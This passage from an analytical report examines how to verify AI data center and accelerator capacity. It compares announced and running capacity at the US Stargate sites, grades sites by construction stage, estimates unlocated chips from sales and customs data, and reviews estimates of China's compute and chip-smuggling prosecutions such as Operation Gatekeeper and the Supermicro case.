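Many announced projects also lack a customer or financing. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer, a tenant and partners. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no later news of it. Projects can also lose tenants that have signed. The developer Fermi lost one in 2025, and its share price fell. According to SynMax's *Vulcan Providing Critical Equity Insights for Data Center Development*, Fermi had cleared its land only that October, which already suggested it would miss its schedule.

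Builders usually open large sites in stages, but headlines tend to give the final size. Cloudburst, a 1.2 GW project in San Marcos, Texas, planned to open only 50 MW in 2026, yet some public estimates list all 1.2 GW for that year. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* calls a proposed SpaceX data center a "10 gigawatt site" in its headline, but the article gives 10 GW as the company's target for everything it builds in 2027.

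Politicians and companies also gain from large numbers. President Trump announced Stargate, the $500 billion data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, at the White House in January 2025. The city council of Abilene, Texas, gave the project an 85% tax abatement, according to KUT News reporting quoted in Off the Kuff's *Data centers and the local housing market*. Officials who have granted such a tax break have good reason to repeat the developer's highest projections. Dates can be promotional too. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* found in early 2026 that 79% of US projects due in 2027 had not begun clearing land. SynMax suspects that companies choose 2027 because it sounds ambitious but is too far off for anyone to check yet.

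Permits take time and money to get, so they are better evidence than announcements, but the plans in an application can still change. At Stargate's site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, the developers applied to build two gas power plants. The application for one of them listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase". For each plant, the developers requested emissions just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, but state regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew both applications and filed for fuel cells instead. An analyst who had estimated the site's power from the turbines would have counted machines that the developers had not secured and later dropped from their plans.

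### The Stargate sites

Epoch AI's April 2026 survey covers all seven US Stargate sites. The table lists the survey's figure for planned facility power at each site, along with any later evidence Epoch has published.

| Site | Planned | Latest construction evidence | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings in use by 1 November | About 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Five of ten buildings roofed on 4 September | 0 |
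| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Structural work but no finished roofs on 22 June | 0 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building framed and partly roofed in March | 0 in April |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February | 0 in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March | 0 in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land in February | 0 in April |

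About 13% of the planned capacity was therefore known to be running by November 2026, all of it at Abilene. (The first building in Milam County was due in October, according to regulatory filings.)

Epoch's survey introduces the other six sites as "under active construction", but at Lordstown Epoch found no large-scale data center construction, only cleared land beside what is mainly a server factory. The town has since banned new data centers.

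The survey's figure for Abilene was probably too high. Epoch counted four buildings as running in April, with a total capacity of 0.6 GW, but it now says the third and fourth started on 23 May. If that is right, only 0.3 GW was running when the survey appeared.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with the developer, Crusoe, on the adjacent 900 MW site, so roughly the same capacity may still be built there, but for Microsoft. DC Hub's directory entry *Oracle/OpenAI Stargate Abilene Expansion +600MW* still lists an OpenAI expansion as under construction, so anyone adding up directory entries could count the same land twice, once for OpenAI and once for Microsoft.

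The 1.4 GW that the developer Vantage reports for its Shackelford County site is IT power. Epoch converts it to 2 GW of facility power because the site will use closed-loop cooling in a hot climate.

Estimates of when the Doña Ana County data center will be ready range from 2027 to 2029. On 10 June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029, because federal regulators opened a full review of the gas pipeline in May and the pipeline company has found no viable route around state land it can't cross. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected the fourth quarter of 2028. An analyst relying on images might miss this delay, since crews can keep building a data center that has no fuel supply.

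### SynMax's estimate of delays in 2026

SynMax estimated for the *Financial Times* that nearly 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of being delayed by more than three months. According to in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026), SynMax used satellite images to follow each site from land clearing to foundation work. It then compared that progress with data from IIR Energy, a research firm that follows public statements and permits and interviews people at the sites.

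For each project, SynMax estimates an earliest, median and latest opening date from how long similar projects took. In early April, it saw land cleared for six buildings at Vantage's Shackelford County campus but construction at only one. It estimated that Vantage could deliver the first building in December at the earliest, or in late 2027 if the project progressed like most comparable ones. Vantage had promised that building for the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported the promise as if it covered the whole 1.4 GW campus, which made the projected delay look far worse.

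OpenAI replied that its construction was "on schedule", Oracle said every site it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same of Milam County. Oracle's claim is hard to accept for Doña Ana County. The public schedule had the site operating in the fourth quarter of 2026, but in March New Mexico's regulators postponed their decision on its power plants until July.

Nebius, which is building a data center for Microsoft in Vineland, New Jersey, told the newspaper that it had delivered all capacity due so far on time. But SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that drone images from 9 March 2026 showed no heat from the first 50 MW building, which had been listed as operational since October. The second building, also listed as operational, was still under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues disagree about the first building, where they saw chillers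 for 25 MW in place by about October and estimate that the other 25 MW followed in January or February. Nebius may have handed over a finished building in which few servers were switched on. Either way, the developer originally promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, and the site missed that date.

SynMax's 40% also depends on which projects it counted. Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute a similar claim, made in a *Bloomberg* article using data from the research firm Sightline Climate, that half of 2026 capacity would be late or canceled. Sightline expected about 12 GW in 2026 and found only 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. It had never expected the speculative projects to open in 2026, so its forecast for the big cloud companies' year-end capacity changed by only about 1% in six months. Sightline and SemiAnalysis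 sell competing forecasts, but their findings are compatible, because many projects can miss their announced dates while experienced builders mostly finish about when a careful forecaster expects.

The best evidence of whether announced capacity opened on time covers the first half of 2026. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* revisits the firm's data from 8 September 2025, which listed 168 projects with 11 GW due by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time. Of the 12 projects whose promised dates SynMax had judged physically impossible, 11 were late. Where the promised date was merely earlier than SynMax's median estimate, 69% of the capacity was late. That is a much weaker result, since half the capacity on the whole list was late.

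Construction in Shackelford County has progressed faster than SynMax's April assessment suggested. By 4 September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* showed five finished roofs, with crews apparently installing cooling at three of the buildings. Epoch usually allows 150 days after a roof is finished for a building to start running, so the first would start by about February 2027, much closer to SynMax's earliest date than to its late-2027 one.

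### Planned and running capacity in China

Epoch has identified about 340 MW of running IT power in Ulanqab, in VNET's four buildings and the first phase of Envision's Galaxy Campus. This figure excludes other companies' data centers in the city. Envision alone plans over 2 GW there, and the city's 89 signed data center contracts are also only announcements until someone finds the buildings. Only 3 of the 86 sites in a copy of Epoch's data were Chinese, which Globaïa's *The Build-out* attributes to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building.

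An analyst can check claims of gigawatt sites running on Chinese chips against the supply of those chips. At Horinger's rate of about 1,500 watts per chip, a site with 1 GW of IT power would hold about 667,000 Ascend 910Cs, slightly more than the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2025. A company could still build the shell, cooling and substation for a gigawatt, but it could not have filled the site with 910Cs that year even if Huawei had sold it every one it shipped. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would need only about 280 MW at the rate Epoch projects for Horinger's next building.

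China also has finished data center space that nobody seems to be using, including the reportedly empty racks in the Horinger New Area. This space would give a state less warning of an increase in computing capacity. If Huawei's three running buildings there match the district average, the company could add about 54 MW by filling their racks, without any construction that a satellite could photograph. Where many finished buildings are partly empty, chip deliveries would be a better early sign of growth than construction.

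### Grading a site

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by grading each building separately and crediting it only with the last stage it has completed. SynMax's *Vulcan the World's Only Weekly Observational Construction Intelligence Platform* describes how the company already does something similar, scoring each project's weekly progress from 0 to 2 and giving half weight to anything before the first structure goes up.

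| Stage | Evidence needed | Chance of running within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Company statement or grid request | 5% |
| Permitted | Approved permit, not just an application | 10% |
| Ground broken | Cleared land or foundations in a dated image | 30% |
| Roofed | Finished roof | 75% |
| Cooled | Cooling installed for the full load | 90% |
| Running | Heat, turning fans or a confirmed start | 100% |

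These percentages are rough judgments, not measured rates. The first two are low because delivering a data center can take more than four years after the land is bought, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The percentage rises most once the roof is on, because Epoch usually allows only five months from then to operation.

Shackelford County is a useful example. Its ten buildings would have about 140 MW of IT power each. On 4 September, five were roofed and the other five had at least cleared land:

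- running: 0 MW
- expected within a year: (5 × 140 × 0.75) + (5 × 140 × 0.30) = 735 MW
- planned: 1,400 MW

An investor would care most about the 735 MW. A state checking compliance with a limit should also plan for all 1,400 MW, because underestimating a rival's site could be worse than overestimating it.

Epoch AI separates current capacity from projected capacity in the same way. It defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, that have the same hardware owner or operator and run specialized AI chips. It lists a site during construction but records no current capacity until a building appears to be running. The Shackelford County site therefore still had zero current capacity in September, although five of its buildings had roofs.

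The later stages are easy to misjudge from satellite images. SynMax had marked two Microsoft buildings in northern Virginia as completed, but a drone flight in December 2025 showed crews still working on them, according to SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update*. The stages can also happen out of order. In 2025 Meta installed accelerators in large tents before the permanent buildings were finished, so an analyst waiting for a permanent roof would have dated the start too late.

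### Capacity that nobody announced

The opposite error is to miss capacity because it was never on a list. SynMax checked its forecasts and found that about 10 GW of US data centers opened by June 2026, including 5.3 GW from projects that weren't in its database the previous September. Its forecast total of 11 GW was almost right, even though half the projects behind it were wrong, because the unlisted capacity that opened nearly offset the promised capacity that didn't.

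The missing projects are more worrying for verification than the late ones. The September list came only 295 days before the end of June. Knuhtsen and colleagues call 10 to 11 months very fast for a single 50 MW building, so crews had probably started work on most of the unlisted capacity by then. Some of it may have been new phases at campuses SynMax already knew about, and the firm says it eventually monitored most of these projects. Still, a commercial database that drew on permits, public statements and site interviews lacked about half the capacity that would open within ten months, in a country where most owners had no reason to hide.

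Some owners have a reason to keep quiet, because local opposition can delay or stop a project. Announcements can also come well after work begins. In Saline Township, where residents opposed the Stargate site, Epoch saw foundation work in an image from 12 March 2026. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported the groundbreaking 12 weeks later.

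## Estimating how much capacity has not been found

SynMax learned how much its September 2025 list had missed only when the missing projects opened. An accounting check can reveal a gap like this earlier. An analyst adds up the accelerators that companies have sold and subtracts the ones that are accounted for:

unlocated capacity = capacity sold − capacity retired − capacity not yet installed − capacity at known sites

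Epoch AI runs a version of this check worldwide. It doesn't subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock. The lag between a chip's sale and its first use matters more, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but assuming Epoch's usual three-month lag, only about 16 million would have been running. The other 4 million, still in warehouses or half-finished computer rooms, would have exceeded the 2.5 million that Epoch AI had found at the 13 sites in its first release.

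### Totals from company accounts

Most chip companies don't publish unit sales, so Epoch AI usually works backward from revenue:

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip ÷ average revenue per chip

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, and its executives' comments give a rough split between chip generations. Epoch estimates that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion through October 2025. That works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Published prices vary at least that much, partly because some are for a chip alone and others for its share of a whole server.

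In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, Epoch's total is about 10.7 million H100e and Nvidia's is 11.5 million, so Epoch is only about 7% low, partly because its two errors offset each other. But the Hopper figures are close partly because Epoch adjusted its model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed a bug that had made its prices too high. The corrected code gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia seemed to have shipped, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which returned the count almost to its earlier level.

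Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that reports its AI revenue. Epoch estimates that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. It calculates each model's price from the cost of its parts and a profit margin of around 60%. The same spending can buy different amounts of computing capacity, depending on which models Google ordered. In January 2026, Epoch revised its assumptions about this mix and about Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total computing capacity by 36%.

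Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows how an error in the estimated total distorts the estimate of how many chips have not been found. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s, but in February Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Epoch's site estimates put about 1.03 million at the New Carlisle and Madison County campuses at the end of 2025. The share located was therefore 41% using Epoch's original total and 74% using the disclosed one, although nobody had found another site. Epoch had derived its original total largely by taking its estimates for the two campuses and guessing what share of all Trainium2s they held, so a coverage figure calculated from that total would mostly have reflected that guess.

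For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates. For 2025, these range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascend chips of all types to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Epoch trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is the most detailed, and settles on 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 each of the 910B and the 910C, or about 390,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rates. That is below Epoch's interval, so the interval mostly covers the case in which SemiAnalysis is roughly right.

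Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch leaves out some chips, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, but thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### What customs and trade data add

Company accounts contain little information about where the chips ended up. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that its ownership data show who owns chips but not which country they are in. Customs records could fill part of this gap because they list the value, date, origin and destination of shipments, and many governments publish monthly totals.

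It is hard to tell from customs records what a shipment contained, because the six-digit product codes used worldwide have no category for AI accelerators, which share codes with other computers and computer parts. A shipment's value isn't enough to determine its computing capacity either. At Epoch's prices, $100 million would buy about 8,300 of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth 1,250 H100e, or about 2,700 B200s, worth 6,750 H100e. An analyst who knew the exact value but not the chip model could misjudge the capacity by a factor of five.

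Adding up every country's imports can count a chip twice, because it may cross one border by itself and another inside a server. Chips that stay in the country where they were made never appear in customs data. These data are therefore more useful for noticing a sudden jump in one country's imports than for estimating the world's stock of chips.

Company filings are more informative about legal sales to China, because Nvidia made separate models for that market. Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk counts nearly 2 million legally purchased Nvidia and AMD accelerators, with a combined capacity of about 460,000 H100 equivalents (90% range 395,000 to 570,000). About three quarters of the chips are H20s, which are weaker and provide just under half of the capacity. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before US export controls began in October 2022, so its Chinese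 sales are hard to separate from the rest.

### Coverage since November 2025

Epoch AI's tracking covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, with 13 sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% coverage on 16 September 2026, with 86 sites. Coverage was 46% on 3 December. The first 13 sites added more than one percentage point each on average, and the next 73 added about 0.4 each. This comparison is rough because the older sites and the world total both kept growing, but gains should shrink when analysts start with the largest sites.

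Coverage can also rise without the discovery of new sites. Between two recent editions, Epoch AI's database grew from 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power to 99 sites with 15.7 GW. Half of that increase came from Colossus 2, whose estimate rose from 946 MW to 1,246 MW.

The site estimates and the world total must also be from the same date. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch had identified facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would be about 3 million. The 20.2 million matches Epoch's total in H100e, not individual chips. But when Epoch published the 15% figure, it had found 2.5 million H100e and compared them with a world total of roughly 15 million. Those 2.5 million would have been 12% of 20.2 million.

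Epoch AI's 90% interval for the share of computing capacity at known sites runs from 30% to 79%. For every 100 H100-equivalents (H100e) at known sites, there would be 233 elsewhere if the share is 30%, and 27 if it is 79%.

Mistakes about individual sites explain little of this range. Epoch's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If these errors were independent, they would mostly cancel across nearly 100 sites, and the sum would probably be within 10% of the true total. Errors that affect many sites, or the world total, at once are a larger problem. For instance, if Epoch assumes too little power per chip, it overestimates the number of chips at every site where it used that assumption.

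The sales figures and the assumed lag before chips start running are both uncertain. Using the totals for the end of 2025, a database that covered 46% of running capacity would cover only 37% of the capacity sold. As a rough illustration, an error of up to a factor of 1.5 in the world total and an independent error of up to a factor of 1.3 in the capacity at known sites would together give an interval about as wide as Epoch's.

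### Unlocated chips are not necessarily hidden

Analysts usually know who owns a chip even when they don't know where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to named companies. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. That is about 14 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Even if these five companies had owned all the capacity at the first 13 sites in Epoch's database, more than 11 million H100e of their capacity would still have been missing from it. That capacity was presumably in ordinary company data centers.

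The "other" category also consists mostly of ordinary buyers, including smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. Many of their data centers may be too small to attract attention. Epoch acknowledges that sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of capacity. At New Carlisle's rate of 790 H100e per megawatt, 100 data centers of 50 MW each would hold about 4 million H100e, more than the whole category.

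Bookkeeping mistakes also end up in the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data reported that Epoch had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "other" owners. This added about 1 million H100e that didn't exist, nearly as much as Colossus 2 had at the time. A remainder with errors this large can't show whether someone is hiding a cluster of 100,000 H100e.

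### Two estimates of China's computing capacity

In 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of how much AI computing capacity China has. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, and Nick Corvino counted the work that chips would have to do. They worked independently until both had finished, and each arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Zakaria estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Domestic and rented chips make up most of the total. His 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and he considers the rented and smuggled chips the least certain. His total is much higher than the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch attributes to China, largely because Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud companies that own them and reports smuggled ones separately. Adding his full total to the capacity of American cloud companies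 would therefore count the rented chips twice.

Corvino's estimate, also published by ChinaTalk, has four steps:

1. Serving chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would take 237,000 H100e running nonstop.
2. Chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
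4. The total is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is operating at a given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

Much of the first step is guesswork. Corvino estimates that business customers account for 50,000 H100e, assuming that their use in China is about 40% of the American level, but says the figure could be between 20,000 and 70,000. Dividing by 0.55 and then by 0.20 multiplies each guess by about nine, so the final estimate varies by about 450,000 H100e across the range for business customers alone.

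The 20% is even more important. Corvino gives a range of 10 to 30%, drawn from conversations and from figures that others have proposed:

| Share of the fleet operating | Implied capacity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e |
| 15% | 3.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e |
| 25% | 2.2 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e |

Corvino says that each percentage point changes the result by roughly 186,000 H100e, which is the average over the whole range. A point changes it by about 500,000 near 10% and by about 133,000 to 147,000 near 20%.

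The last step may also count some idle time twice, because Corvino has already allowed for inference chips waiting for work and training clusters between runs. If 20% is the share of the fleet computing at a given moment, the last step should divide only the work itself, which is 237,000 H100e for inference and a year-round average of about 34,000 for training. That would give about 1.4 million H100e, which is below Zakaria's whole range. If "operating" includes chips that are in service but momentarily idle, the same correction gives about 2.4 million.

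The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence. Zakaria's 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and Corvino's utilization range gives 1.9 to 5.6 million before allowing for any other error. Corvino's range covers almost all of Zakaria's, so Corvino's method could hardly have contradicted Zakaria's. The comparison does make a total of 200,000 or 20 million look unlikely, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Corvino also acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

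### Estimating the total from two lists

*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate how many sites are missing without knowing how many chips companies have sold. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many fish in a new catch have marks. Analysts could do the same with two independent lists of data centers:

estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both lists

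Suppose one team finds 60 sites from permits and another finds 50 from satellite images, with 30 sites on both lists. The image team found half of the permit team's sites. If it also found half of all the sites in the country, the country has about 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 are missing. Because the lists are short, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 84 to 115 sites, even when it accounts only for chance.

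The teams also have to recognize when they have found the same site. Google's Omaha permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions, so a team working from permits and a team working from news reports could easily list that site under different names. If the teams in the example overlooked five of their 30 matches, they would estimate 60 × 50 ÷ 25 = 120 sites instead of 100.

Dependence between the lists is harder to correct, and it usually makes the estimate too low. A site with a press release, a public permit and a large cooling system is easy for everyone to find. Both teams will tend to find such sites and miss the same quiet ones, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would. In another invented example, each team finds 60% of the well-publicized sites and 10% of the quiet ones:

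| Invented example | Publicized sites | Quiet sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| On list A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| On list B | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| On both lists | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 132 |

The teams have found 103 sites between them and would conclude that they were missing about 29. They are actually missing 97.

Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for the quiet sites depends on a single match. Two matches would lower it from 100 to 50, and with none it could not be calculated. A third list can help analysts detect dependence between the lists, but only if its compilers found their sites in a different way.

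Lists of AI data centers are likely to overlap more than independent lists would. For example, Epoch learned of the Goodnight data center in Texas from Aterio, another tracker. An analyst comparing the two lists would have to leave out every site that one tracker had learned about from the other. Even then, both might depend on the same news reports and permit files.

If neither team had any chance of finding the quiet sites, the calculation would leave them out. Each team in the example would find 60 sites, 36 of them on both lists, and the estimated total would be 100. The teams would think they had missed 16 sites when they had missed 116.

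## Tracing smuggled accelerators

Some of the chips missing from Epoch's site database are in China, in violation of US export controls. People who trace smuggled chips start with a purchase and try to follow the chips to whoever ended up with them, which is the opposite direction from analysts who study buildings.

As of early December 2026, exporters need a US license to ship advanced accelerators to China. The first controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and similar chips. A year later the Commerce Department added the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay just below the first limits. It restricted the weaker H20 in April 2025 and relented that July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. Commerce now licenses the more powerful H200 case by case. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026,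 according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, though these may not all have been delivered. Nvidia's most powerful chips, such as the B200 and B300, are still barred from China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed licenses for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further requirement for data centers that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

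The presence of an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center does not prove smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. An H200 that was in China in 2024 had almost certainly been smuggled, but one that arrived in late 2026 may have been exported under a license. To show a breach, an investigator needs to know which chip it is and when and how it left the last country where it was legal.

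### What each kind of evidence can show

In the best-documented cases, a company outside China that looked like an ordinary buyer ordered the chips, and someone then sent them on to China with false paperwork. The steps leave different records, and none covers the whole route.

Court filings contain the most detail, because prosecutors can get bank records, messages and recordings that outsiders never see. An indictment only sets out what prosecutors hope to prove, so a guilty plea, which is an admission, is stronger evidence. Prosecutors also tend to give values in dollars, so analysts have to guess the mix of chips to estimate how many there were. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case to about 80,000 chips by assuming that half of them were B200s.

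Company registries show who owns a buyer and what business it claims to be in. In a prosecution in Tampa, Florida, the chips were bought by a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never completed a property deal (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). A registry check might flag such a company but wouldn't show what the company shipped.

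Tender and procurement documents can show which organization sought a chip. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts. Private companies rarely have to publish their tenders, so this method works best for public institutions, which may not be the largest buyers.

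Sellers in China have little reason to hide, because selling these chips is legal there. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among listings that gave a stock figure, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for cards about 400. If all 132 listings matched one average or the other, the total would be between 53,000 and 158,000 GPUs. CNAS estimates the implied stock at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can advertise the same servers, and a seller can list chips it only hopes to get.

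Trade databases sometimes describe individual shipments. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Both groups could find only shipments whose paperwork identified the chips.

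Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead compares two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would create a gap like this if they gave Malaysian customs a false destination and Chinese customs the true origin. At the conversion rate in Epoch's Supermicro estimate, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e. But Malaysia may have recorded some legitimate servers as exports to Hong Kong or another stop on the way to China. Some may also have been ordinary computers, which share trade codes with AI servers, as Tom's Hardware points out.

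A seller's records and site visits are useful because they can clear a buyer as well as incriminate one. If the chips are installed where the buyer said they would be, nobody has diverted them yet. But visits can fail. Epoch's list of alleged smuggling includes 2,400 chips ordered by a broker calling himself William, even though, according to a report Epoch quotes, his $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia.

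### Operation Gatekeeper

The US government announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that the scheme received $50 million in transfers from China and that the government seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Prosecutors also charged the head of an IT services company in Virginia and the owner of a technology company in New York (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

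The $160 million figure includes attempts, so it is a poor guide to how many chips arrived. Court papers cited by The Wire China show that Hsu ordered 2,400 GPUs from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,200 each. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 GPUs, almost four times the 1,776 that Epoch, relying on the plea deal, counts as having reached China.

Journalists then traced the money further than the Justice Department's announcement had. The court papers showed that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and that Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount two days later as a deposit. The Wire China found regulatory filings in which one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it as a subsidiary of Shengda. Shengda did not respond to questions, but its English website and Fortune Global's site disappeared after the reporters emailed Shengda.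 The supplier's description is evidence that Shengda was behind the purchase, but it doesn't show who used the chips.

Two thirds of the GPUs in the Lenovo order were H200s. According to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), the government announced the case on the same day that President Trump announced Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

### The Supermicro servers

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro: Wally Liaw, its cofounder; Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 on behalf of buyers in China. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips.

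The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the intermediary ordered, though many accounts treat it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest. They also allege that most of the intermediary's servers ended up there, but don't give a total. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

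Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 check, but prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown nonworking dummies after the real servers had gone to China. Prosecutors also allege that Sun and others falsified serial numbers before a Commerce Department inspection that December. If the allegation about the dummies is true, the staff may still have counted the machines correctly. The inspectors would have learned much more by switching on a few servers chosen at random.

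AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) includes responses from Supermicro and Nvidia. Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating. Nvidia said it doesn't service or support diverted systems and called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro's independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate.

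The case became stronger in November 2026, when Sun pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to testify if asked. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but no court has yet tested the amounts or Liaw's part in it.

A smaller case in Taiwan also involves Supermicro employees. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would amount to 592 chips at the usual eight per server. The prosecutors called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure". The case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

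### Megaspeed's missing chips

Bloomberg reporters, quoted by Epoch, found that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or about 111,000 H100e, that Nvidia had not cataloged there.

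Subtracting one count from the other doesn't show where the missing chips went. The counts may be from different dates, and some chips may have been in storage or in transit. Epoch lists all 50,000 as allegedly diverted, but its model allows that none of them may have reached China.

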